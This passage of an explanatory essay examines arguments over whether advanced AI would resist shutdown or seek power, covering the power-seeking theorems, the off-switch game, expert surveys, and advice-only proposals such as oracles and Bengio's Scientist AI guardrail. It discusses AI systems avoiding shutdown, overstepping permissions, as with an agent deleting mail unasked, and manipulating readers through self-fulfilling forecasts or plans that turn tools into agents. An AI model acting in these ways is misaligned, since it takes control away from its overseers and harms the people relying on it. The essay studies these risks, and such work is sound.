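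The theorems are about what is true for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning them to the states. In the small example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can go to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. In general, suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, with different states in the same pattern. Then, under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second.

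Turner and colleagues studied shutdown in agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They showed that when other long-run outcomes are available, such agents tend to avoid a state they can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

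The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally, and they count every reassignment of rewards equally. The shutdown result also treats being off as a single state that the agent cannot leave. The paper's best-known warning, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, takes power from others.

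### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

The theorems describe optimal planners, which trained systems need not be. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expected their main conclusions to carry over. A deeper problem is that a system trained with a reward need not pursue that reward. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may only acquire habits that happen to pass them, with no plan for getting more reward in future. Turner has since said he was wrong not to listen to this objection earlier. Defenders of the theorems can still say it helps to know what an ideal planner would do, since developers are trying to make their systems plan better.

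The goals of real machines are not drawn at random. Most ways of shuffling the addresses on a sack of letters would send them to the wrong houses, but that doesn't mean most letters go astray. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about the theorems of Turner and colleagues. A system that gives its highest reward to being shut down will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues had noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might be hard to find one that did not encourage harmful power-seeking.

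The philosopher Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how shutdown is described. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states that the machine can never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best under most reward functions. The small example has the same weakness. If the switched-off machine could sit on any of ten shelves, and each shelf counted as a separate outcome, staying on would be best in only 2 of 12 cases.

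One could reply that no sensible machine would care which shelf it was on. In that case, the rewards of similar states are correlated, and counting states as if they were independent cannot predict a machine's behaviour. This is a serious objection to using the theorems as forecasts, because the choice of which outcomes to list largely determines the result.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds little support for Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and proves that they are just as likely to favour the first of any two courses of action as the second. When facing a single choice among several acts, Sia is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing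 each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so a bid for power would be far from certain.

Even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, a choice that many plans share can be likely to be best. In the small example, shutting down is as likely to beat "stay on and take the first outcome" as to lose to it, and the same goes for the second outcome. Staying on is best in 2 cases out of 3 because two of the three plans include it. Gallow finds a related effect when decisions come in sequence, since an agent with random desires is then more likely to favour choices that leave more choices open later. He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. The world can continue in many ways after Sia has shut down, and her desires may be about how it continues. He adds that if she is very disruptive, keeping herself alive might leave more to chance than dying.

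Critics questioned how Gallow had assigned probabilities to the possible desires of his hypothetical machine. In an online exchange about a draft, he replied that he had chosen the most natural way he could find, and asked what other distribution they had in mind. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who says that a machine would "probably" seek power without saying where its goals come from.

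Gallow also finds that Sia would tend to protect her desires from change, as Bostrom supposed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. If they are right, a machine could pursue its present goal efficiently and still have no reason to stop its developers from giving it another.

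### How far a machine would go

These objections do little damage to Russell's coffee example, which concerns a machine with a known, unfinished task and doesn't involve counting anything. Gallow has his own version, in which Sia's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. She would be foolish to enhance her mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk, but she would have to stay on until she delivered it. The case for expecting a machine to avoid shutdown during a task is therefore much stronger than the case for expecting it to accumulate power, though this reason to stay on ends once the milk has arrived.

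Even a machine with a reason to stay on might do little to avoid being shut down. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that a machine would pursue so much power that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power would be useful to it or that it would pursue some. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point with nation-states, which seek power but do not always try to wipe out their rivals.

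*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not predict much. It can be hard to say which of a machine's options would give it more power without knowing its goals.

Thorstad's restraint depends on the other things he values, and a machine might lack them. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available. It refused the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that systems trained on human writing are unlikely to interpret their instructions so crudely.

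It is some evidence, and it counts against stories in which a brilliant machine cannot understand what people mean. But it concerns what a chatbot wrote about an imaginary case. Yue's agent would probably also have given the right answer if asked whether it should delete mail without permission.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives a reason to worry that does not depend on averaging over random goals. Thornley wants to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Some would try to get it pressed, which would make them useless even though it would not show a will to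 survive. He presents the theorems as a guide for engineers, who can look for a condition that a safe agent need not meet.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a machine that would have a positive reason to let people stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a human. The robot can disable its off-switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Its only aim is to do what is best for the human.

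Suppose the robot is the mail assistant and the action is cancelling an order. Cancelling would be worth either 10 or −10 to the manager, and the assistant puts the chance of 10 at 60 per cent. Switching off is worth 0. Its three choices then have these average values:

- cancel without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The last figure depends on the manager knowing which case she is in, so that she allows the cancellation when it helps her and stops it when it doesn't. The assistant gains 4 by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by letting her decide. It does better if it thinks the action could turn out either way, and gains nothing if it is already certain.

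If the manager chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than cancelling at once only if e is below 0.4. If the assistant were 99 per cent sure that cancelling was good, waiting would be better only if the manager were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In this simple version, a confident assistant should wait only if the manager is less likely to be wrong than it is. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake, and finds a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes.

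Sometimes the robot should not wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But an overconfident machine could treat competent adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model where the human signals her preferences to the robot. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

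Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use to them. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot less valuable, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions available. Their model also gives the robot no other way to learn what the human wants. A robot that had another way might disable the switch first, then find out what the human wants and decide for itself.

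The game is a partial answer to both LeCun and Omohundro. In a 2015 interview that the paper cites, LeCun, Facebook's AI expert, said a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to. The game shows that a machine can have such a reason if it is sure of its goal and doubts the judgment of the person at the switch. It has no such reason if it aims to serve that person and treats her reaching for the switch as evidence that it has made a mistake. The proof applies to a machine that already has this aim, and developers cannot assume that a system they train with rewards has it.

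### How experts divide

Experts disagree about this in a fairly regular way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 per cent replied. About 66 per cent of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

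Most respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the other claims at issue here divided them:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
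| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Field found that the answers clustered. People who thought that future AIs would be tools also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others exaggerated the risks. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, drives for self-preservation and control will emerge on their own, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations, and many individuals hold a mixture of the two views. The last row of the table implies that many people who thought the risks were overstated also thought that researchers should be concerned about them.

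Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's thesis about instrumental goals, or had heard only the name, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Among those more familiar with it, 29 per cent believed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

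That may be so, but the survey cannot show it, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story for comparison. None of the passages changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

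The groups were also small, with at most ten safety researchers, many of whom came from an AI safety fellowship that Field himself attended. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. However, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described a broadly similar three-way split. Some experts thought it implausible that society would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The report also recorded broad agreement that AI systems at the time were too limited to pose a significant risk of this kind. Both documents predate the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026, so neither can show whether those events changed any expert's mind.

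## Whether a system that only gives advice would be safe

An advice-only system answers questions or proposes plans and leaves every action to people. The purchasing manager's mail assistant was advice-only while it just drafted replies for her to send. Much of the argument about machine goals seems not to apply to such a system. If it can only put words on a screen, it cannot cancel an order or disable its off-switch, whatever its training favoured.

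### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building AI this way. In 2011 he was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that wanted to make future AI safe. He discussed its work with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who took its warnings seriously. Their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an early version of the proposal. Karnofsky published a fuller one in a 2012 critique of the institute, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in part.

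His model was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program never touches the steering wheel. Karnofsky thought that almost any AI could work like this, because its job divides into two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D.
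2. Either display A, with its likely consequences, or carry it out.

In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched the first step as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and selects the action with the highest score. Only the prediction would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. The programmer could make the program report the selected action as easily as execute it. Karnofsky argued that such a program might misread a question but would have no reason to trick anyone, because it contained no instruction to bring about a result in the world.

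He also wrote that an advice-only design "ought to be our default picture" of how advanced AI would work, since practically all existing software could run that way and usually did. He told Tallinn that people would not connect such software to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. He called hooking up a car to follow Google Maps "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

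Karnofsky anticipated three objections. To the claim that powerful AI would have to come from a program rewriting itself, he replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If the adviser needed more data, it could describe the data and explain why it would help, and people could decide whether to collect it. He also considered a reckless team that built an agent to get ahead of its rivals. Such a team would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore safety theory too, so he thought the remedy was security against such teams.

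He agreed with Tallinn that a very capable adviser would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried about somebody using it to take control of the world. But he defended the claim that harm would come only from the users.

Tallinn had two main doubts. He thought Karnofsky had left all the difficulties hidden in the prediction step. A program that could predict better than people in every field would also have to be extremely capable, and he asked what would stop it from seizing resources to work on a very hard question. Karnofsky saw no mechanism that would lead it to seize resources. He said that people consider actions without performing them, and that a formula that turns data into predictions does not interfere with the world.

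Tallinn also doubted that an adviser would remain one for long. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the adviser about what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that queried it about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that this would probably be easy, but did not expect sensible developers to do it. Tallinn saw a less than 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent, that the first general AI would be an adviser, have no side effects and never be used to create another kind of AI.

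### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's 2012 critique had suggested that advice-only AI would make the Singularity Institute's research unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that an adviser and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their behavior. Both would need to model the world, find the user in that model, and work out what the user wanted. He concluded that building either one safely would require the same specialists.

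Yudkowsky then argued that "just show people the plan" stops sounding safe once someone tries to write the program. Even Google Maps has to use shortcuts instead of checking every route, and solving harder problems depends heavily on such shortcuts. Anyone can calculate exactly what a given series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, yet he noted that it took researchers 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A general planner would face far harder searches, and the plan it found would depend on both the user's request and which plans its search happened to find easily.

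People may not be able to evaluate the plan a system displays. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If an adviser recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as promised. Designers could have the program prefer plans that users understand or like, but the user's reaction would then become part of what it optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

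The example fits a program that scores its answers by what happens after someone reads them, but not Google Maps, which scores roads and has no model of the driver's feelings. Karnofsky's case therefore depends on whether developers can make a general adviser useful without scoring its answers by their consequences. Developers have since trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, which rewards an answer for its effect on a reader.

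Yudkowsky also denied that advice-only AI was an obvious idea that the institute had neglected. Leading researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not come up with it, and people who dismissed the institute's work each had a different solution that they considered obvious. He argued that most software acts without first making suggestions to a user, and that people forget this because they notice the programs that do. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

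Finally, he said that choosing between an adviser and an agent was a job for specialists, who would need to know exactly what is gained when a plan goes through a human. He admitted that he had not got far working this out himself. This is the most important question about advice-only systems, and some arithmetic helps answer it.

### How advice can do harm

The safety of a system that only gives advice depends on the people who review that advice. Suppose a system proposes 100,000 plans, 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Five harmful plans get through, compared with 100 if every plan were carried out. That is good enough if a harmful plan means a late delivery, but not if one of the five could start an epidemic. To bring the expected number of harmful plans that get through below one, the reviewers would have to catch more than 99 per cent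 of them.

The reviewers would also have to stay alert. If they wrongly reject 5 per cent of the harmless plans, that adds 4,995 rejections, and fewer than 2 in 100 of all their rejections prevent any harm. Reviewers whose rejections are nearly always mistaken are likely to start approving plans too readily, much as the programmer testing Claude Code did when he tired of its questions.

The catch rate would not stay at 95 per cent if the developer trained the system on the reviewers' decisions. The system would get no reward for a harmful plan that reviewers caught, but it would get as much reward for one they missed as for a good plan. Training would therefore remove the kinds of harm that reviewers can see and leave the rest. This would happen even if the system had no intention to deceive.

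A forecast can do harm even if it is accurate and everyone reads it carefully. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 0.1 if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast p, frightened depositors raise the chance to 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast is accurate only if it equals the chance that results from publishing it:

p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so 0.2p = 0.1 and p = 0.5

If the chance of a bank run is 0.1 when nobody publishes a forecast, a forecaster who publishes that figure raises it to 0.18. If she corrects her forecast to 0.18, the risk rises to 0.244, and every further correction brings it closer to 0.5. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and publishing it makes a run five times as likely as publishing nothing. The problem is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run in 1948 to illustrate what he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. But a forecaster with a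 reputation for being right influences depositors more than a rumour does.

Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, which leaves the bank's risk of failure at 30 per cent, but panic at anything higher, which raises the risk to 99. Forecasts of 30 and 99 per cent would then both be accurate if published. Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, gives an accurate forecast p an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the 30 per cent forecast and about 0.01 for the 99 per cent one. If developers train a system to keep its penalty low, and let the effects of publication count, they reward it for publishing the forecast that causes the panic. The system can learn to do this without having any goal of ruining the bank, because the penalty is lower when the outcome is nearly certain.

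Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described another route to harm in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks an adviser for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the adviser itself, which may be the cleverest thing its owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the adviser into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so, either through a complicated scheme or by having people consult the adviser constantly and always do what it recommends.

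The argument assumes only a thorough search for good plans, although the title suggests that tools have desires. One reader sensibly objected that if the instruction is to make a million paperclips and stop, creating an agent that never stops would be a bad plan. Armstrong replied that an adviser told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. He accepted that he had shown this only for a toy case and that it was an open question how far it applied to real systems.

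Karnofsky could answer that a person still has to read the plan and agree to it, but the purchasing manager might well agree. Her assistant could point out that suppliers in Asia write at night, and that letting it reply on its own would save a day on each order. That advice would be honest and, on the evidence she has, probably good. Another reader asked Armstrong how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This danger is more ordinary than a hidden scheme, and making the adviser honest would not prevent it.

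### Oracles, services and limits on autonomy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into three kinds. Tallinn had already passed the scheme on to Karnofsky before the book came out. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Bostrom thought an oracle's owners might need to restrain it. They could limit its answers to yes, no or a probability, and cap the resources it may use. They could also put the same question to several oracles built in slightly different ways, and show people the answer only if all of them agreed. This would help catch errors unless all the oracles made the same one.

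Karnofsky complained that this literature assumed an agent trapped in a box, whereas the advisory system he proposed would have no motives to contain. Bostrom answered that a powerful enough search may not stay tool-like. It may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. If the software also plans its own search intelligently, for instance by deciding what to find out and how to get more computing power, it may begin to behave like an agent while still working on the answer.

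In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle that gains nothing from influencing its readers. On a random fraction of occasions, a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it. The developers score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the erased answer with what then happened. For the bank, this oracle would answer 0.1, because that is the risk if nobody reads the forecast. It gets no reward for causing a panic, but its forecast is too low if the bank publishes it, because publication raises the risk to 0.18.

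Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needed a single all-purpose machine. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources and then delivers the result. In drug research, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict which were toxic, while people chose the disease and decided what to test. Drexler thought even AI research could be automated this way. He argued that services could provide the same abilities as general agents, and sooner, though he did not say such agents were impossible.

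Drexler's proposal deals well with a machine that pursues one goal for years, since no part of the system has a task that lasts that long. It is less clear that limiting each part limits the system as a whole. A company can pursue a market for decades even if every employee has a narrow task. Much depends on who or what connects the services and decides which to call next. The technology has also developed differently from what Drexler described. A single language model now translates, writes code and summarises research, although companies still sell its work one request at a time and can limit each request.

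Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow some agents. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system can be very strong in one or two of these and remain what he calls Tool AI. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, and a brilliant general adviser can leave the decisions to people. He would prevent developers from building a system that combines all three at or above the level of the best humans, at least until people know how to control one.

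Aguirre wants governments to enforce this by capping the computation used to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. They would hold developers strictly liable, even without negligence, for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and shield developers of more limited systems from that liability. The riskiest systems would also need strong guarantees of safety before release.

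The amount of computation a system uses is a reasonable indicator of its intelligence and generality but a poor indicator of its autonomy. An adviser and an agent may run on the same trained network and differ only in a short program that carries out the network's answers. A cap on the computation used to run the system would slow the agent but would not stop a user from writing that program. Liability would address this case better, provided the law makes clear whether the company that trained the adviser or the user who connected it to the program is liable.

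### The Scientist AI

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the most detailed proposal for a safe adviser in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act (which they call affordances). The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no way to act except by reporting probabilities.

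It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates how probable Y is, given X. It averages over the theories instead of trusting the best one:

P(Y given X) = sum over theories T of P(T given the data) × P(Y given X and T)

A theory's weight, P(T given the data), depends on how simple it is and how well it predicted the data. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90 per cent and puts the chance that a new chemical will poison a river at 0.1 per cent, while another has a weight of 10 per cent and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The weighted average is about 3.1 per cent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 0.1 per cent, and might let a factory go ahead.

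The Scientist AI is supposed to learn what is true, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, including their lies, mistakes and flattery. Its developers would therefore relabel the text before training, a step they call contextualization. They would label direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that someone said it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, gives the example of a claim that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record who made the claim and in what context, and the system would estimate whether it is true. Similarly, the system would treat an angry threat in a novel as evidence about the author and characters, not as behaviour to imitate.

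#### How it is meant to avoid goals

The main safeguard is how the system is trained. A system trained by reinforcement learning earns reward by changing its environment. The Scientist AI would only adjust its own parameters to fit a fixed dataset, and nothing that happened after it answered a question would affect its training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It rules out training on users' ratings. It also removes the incentive to cause a bank run by announcing one, which a system might otherwise do because runs are easy to predict.

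The 2025 paper adds three other measures. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot pursue a plan from one to the next. It also gives simpler theories more weight, which makes hidden agendas less likely. A theory that takes 10 extra bits to describe starts with 1/1,024 as much weight, and one that included a scheming agent would probably need many more extra bits. Finally, the training objective should have only one correct answer to each question, so that the system cannot steer people by choosing among correct answers.

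That last condition can fail. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and the answer could be anything. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. But if that assumption contradicts what the system has learned about the world, the question can have the same problem. They suggest running a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm.

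#### How it would vet an agent

The group expects companies to build agents anyway, and wants the Scientist AI to be a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, such as running a command or ordering a chemical, ordinary software gets the Scientist AI's estimate of how likely the action is to cause each harm on a specified list. The software blocks the action if an estimate is above a limit that people have set. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail fails to recognise.

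The 2026 version compares acting with not acting. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the predicted chance of a certain harm is 1 per cent if the system withholds an answer and 2 per cent if it gives one. Giving the answer raises the log-odds by about 0.7, which means the odds of harm roughly double. If the limit on the increase is 0.5, the software withholds the answer and can fall back on a safe alternative. A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would also increase the log-odds by about 0.7, so the test measures the relative increase in the odds of harm rather than their overall level. The people who set the limit would need to choose a separate one for each kind of harm.

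Unlike human reviewers, such a guardrail would not get bored. If it caught 99.9 per cent of the 100 harmful plans in the earlier example, the expected number that got through would fall from 5 to 0.1. Nobody has shown that it could catch that many. In the short term, the group planned to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model, which would start with the tendency to imitate humans that the full design is meant to avoid.

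#### The 2026 safety argument and its limits

In July 2026 LawZero announced a formal safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. In the underlying paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among all possible predictors and that nothing in the training would favour them.

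Suppose a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance. The probability of all 20 occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if a single flaw, such as underestimating anything that happens in a laboratory, could cause all 20, the disaster would be as likely as the flaw. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would have no reason to favour such a flaw. That makes it an accident rather than a strategy, but the size of the risk still depends on how often such accidents happen in real networks.

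The theorem is also narrower than the announcement may suggest. It measures safety against the best prediction the data would support, so the guardrail may miss a danger that the data do not reveal. The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, or scattered mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method, and sorting billions of sentences into facts and claims is a large part of the job.

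Consequence-invariance may be hard for a business to maintain. It forbids developers from letting the results of deployment influence which predictor they use next. A company breaks this rule when it drops an unpopular version and keeps one its customers like, even if it never trains on customer ratings. Over several generations, this selection would favour predictors that please people.

Karnofsky's critique quoted an older objection by Yudkowsky to question-answering machines. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and which ideas to pursue. The new design partly addresses this objection by dividing the work. One component, the Explainer, generates arguments that might bear on a question, such as a sketch of a mathematical proof, and the predictor estimates whether they are true. Any planning beyond that belongs in separate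 code that people can inspect. For scientific research, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out.

Tallinn's objection still applies to this design. A user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility themselves, and would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent it. If their argument works, an honest adviser need not turn itself into an agent, but people could still turn it into one.

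### Karnofsky's prediction and what companies built

For a few years Karnofsky's prediction looked good. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the most capable AI available to the public could only answer questions in a window, unlike the goal-driven machine the Singularity Institute had expected. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 online discussion, one participant credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing such systems. Another noted that chatbots interpreted ordinary requests with a good deal of common sense, although safety researchers had expected even simple instructions to be very hard to convey to a machine.

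But the same participant who gave Karnofsky credit thought that the writer Gwern Branwen was winning the argument. Gwern had replied to Karnofsky that systems that act for themselves would be more capable and valuable than advisers. By 2023, developers were hurrying to turn chatbots into agents. Within weeks of GPT-4's release that March, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried it out and repeated the process. This was almost exactly Tallinn's "master" program, though with more harmless goals. By 2025, according to Aguirre, the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems.

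Karnofsky was right that a programmer can separate an answer from its execution. Without the software that carries out its commands, a language model can only give advice. But he was wrong about what people would do with that choice. Connecting a model to the world was easy and tempting. People did it long before they could be very confident that it was safe, and even Summer Yue, an alignment researcher, connected one to her own inbox.

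He also misjudged how developers would make such a machine. He told Tallinn that they would probably need to understand general intelligence before they could program it, and that nearly all useful superhuman programs were closer to human-written than self-taught. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and language models later acquired much broader abilities by training on text. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had described a machine like that. Dario Amodei, who joined the 2011 phone call and now runs Anthropic, came closer when he said that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what happened.

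The change in method matters for safety because Karnofsky expected people to be able to check how the system chose its advice. His adviser would list its options and their scores, so a user could see why one ranked highest. A language model has no such list. It can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is more output from the same network and may not describe how the network reached the answer. Reviewers therefore have to judge most plans from the plans alone, which is the situation Yudkowsky warned about with the cancer protein.

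In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute for assuming that advanced AI would have goals. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI and now considered them much more important. In a 2022 essay, "Why Would AI 'Aim' to Defeat Humanity?", he argued that developers who train powerful systems by trial and error could unintentionally produce systems that have their own aims and deceive people to achieve them. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which was by then selling AI agents.

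## Why tools are turned into agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect advice-only systems to lose out to agents, whereas Karnofsky expected developers to stop at advice. A system that acts saves its owner time because it doesn't wait for human approval, and a system that makes its own choices also learns more. Both reasons are about what people gain by building and buying agents, so neither requires software to want anything, despite the title.

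### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant takes two minutes to draft a reply and she takes two minutes to check it. Together they finish 15 letters an hour. If a new version drafts instantly, they finish 30, and no further improvement in the assistant can raise that figure. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a fraction p of a job's time goes to a part that someone makes s times faster, then

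overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If only half of a process can be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 2, however fast that half becomes. Gwern applies the law to automated trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which is a severe disadvantage against rivals who have removed their overseers.

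The temptation to remove the person grows as the machine improves. If the assistant takes two minutes to write a draft and the manager takes two minutes to review it, dropping her review doubles the output. Once the assistant drafts in 12 seconds, her review takes up 91 per cent of the time, and dropping it multiplies the output by 11, even though the review is no less useful than before.

Amdahl's law applies to steps that must follow one another. A company with a backlog of letters can hire a second reviewer or check only the letters that involve money, but a trading firm can't speed up a single decision this way, because the decision still has to wait for a person. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where decisions must be made within seconds. In most office work, the company has to weigh the cost of a review against what it saves.

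Suppose her two minutes cost the company $1, one draft in 100 contains a serious mistake, and she catches 90 per cent of those. Checking saves money if a mistake costs more than about $111. If a better assistant makes a serious mistake in only one draft in 1,000, that threshold rises to about $1,111. As machines improve, companies that reason this way will first stop reviewing routine work and will keep reviewing decisions where one mistake could ruin the company.

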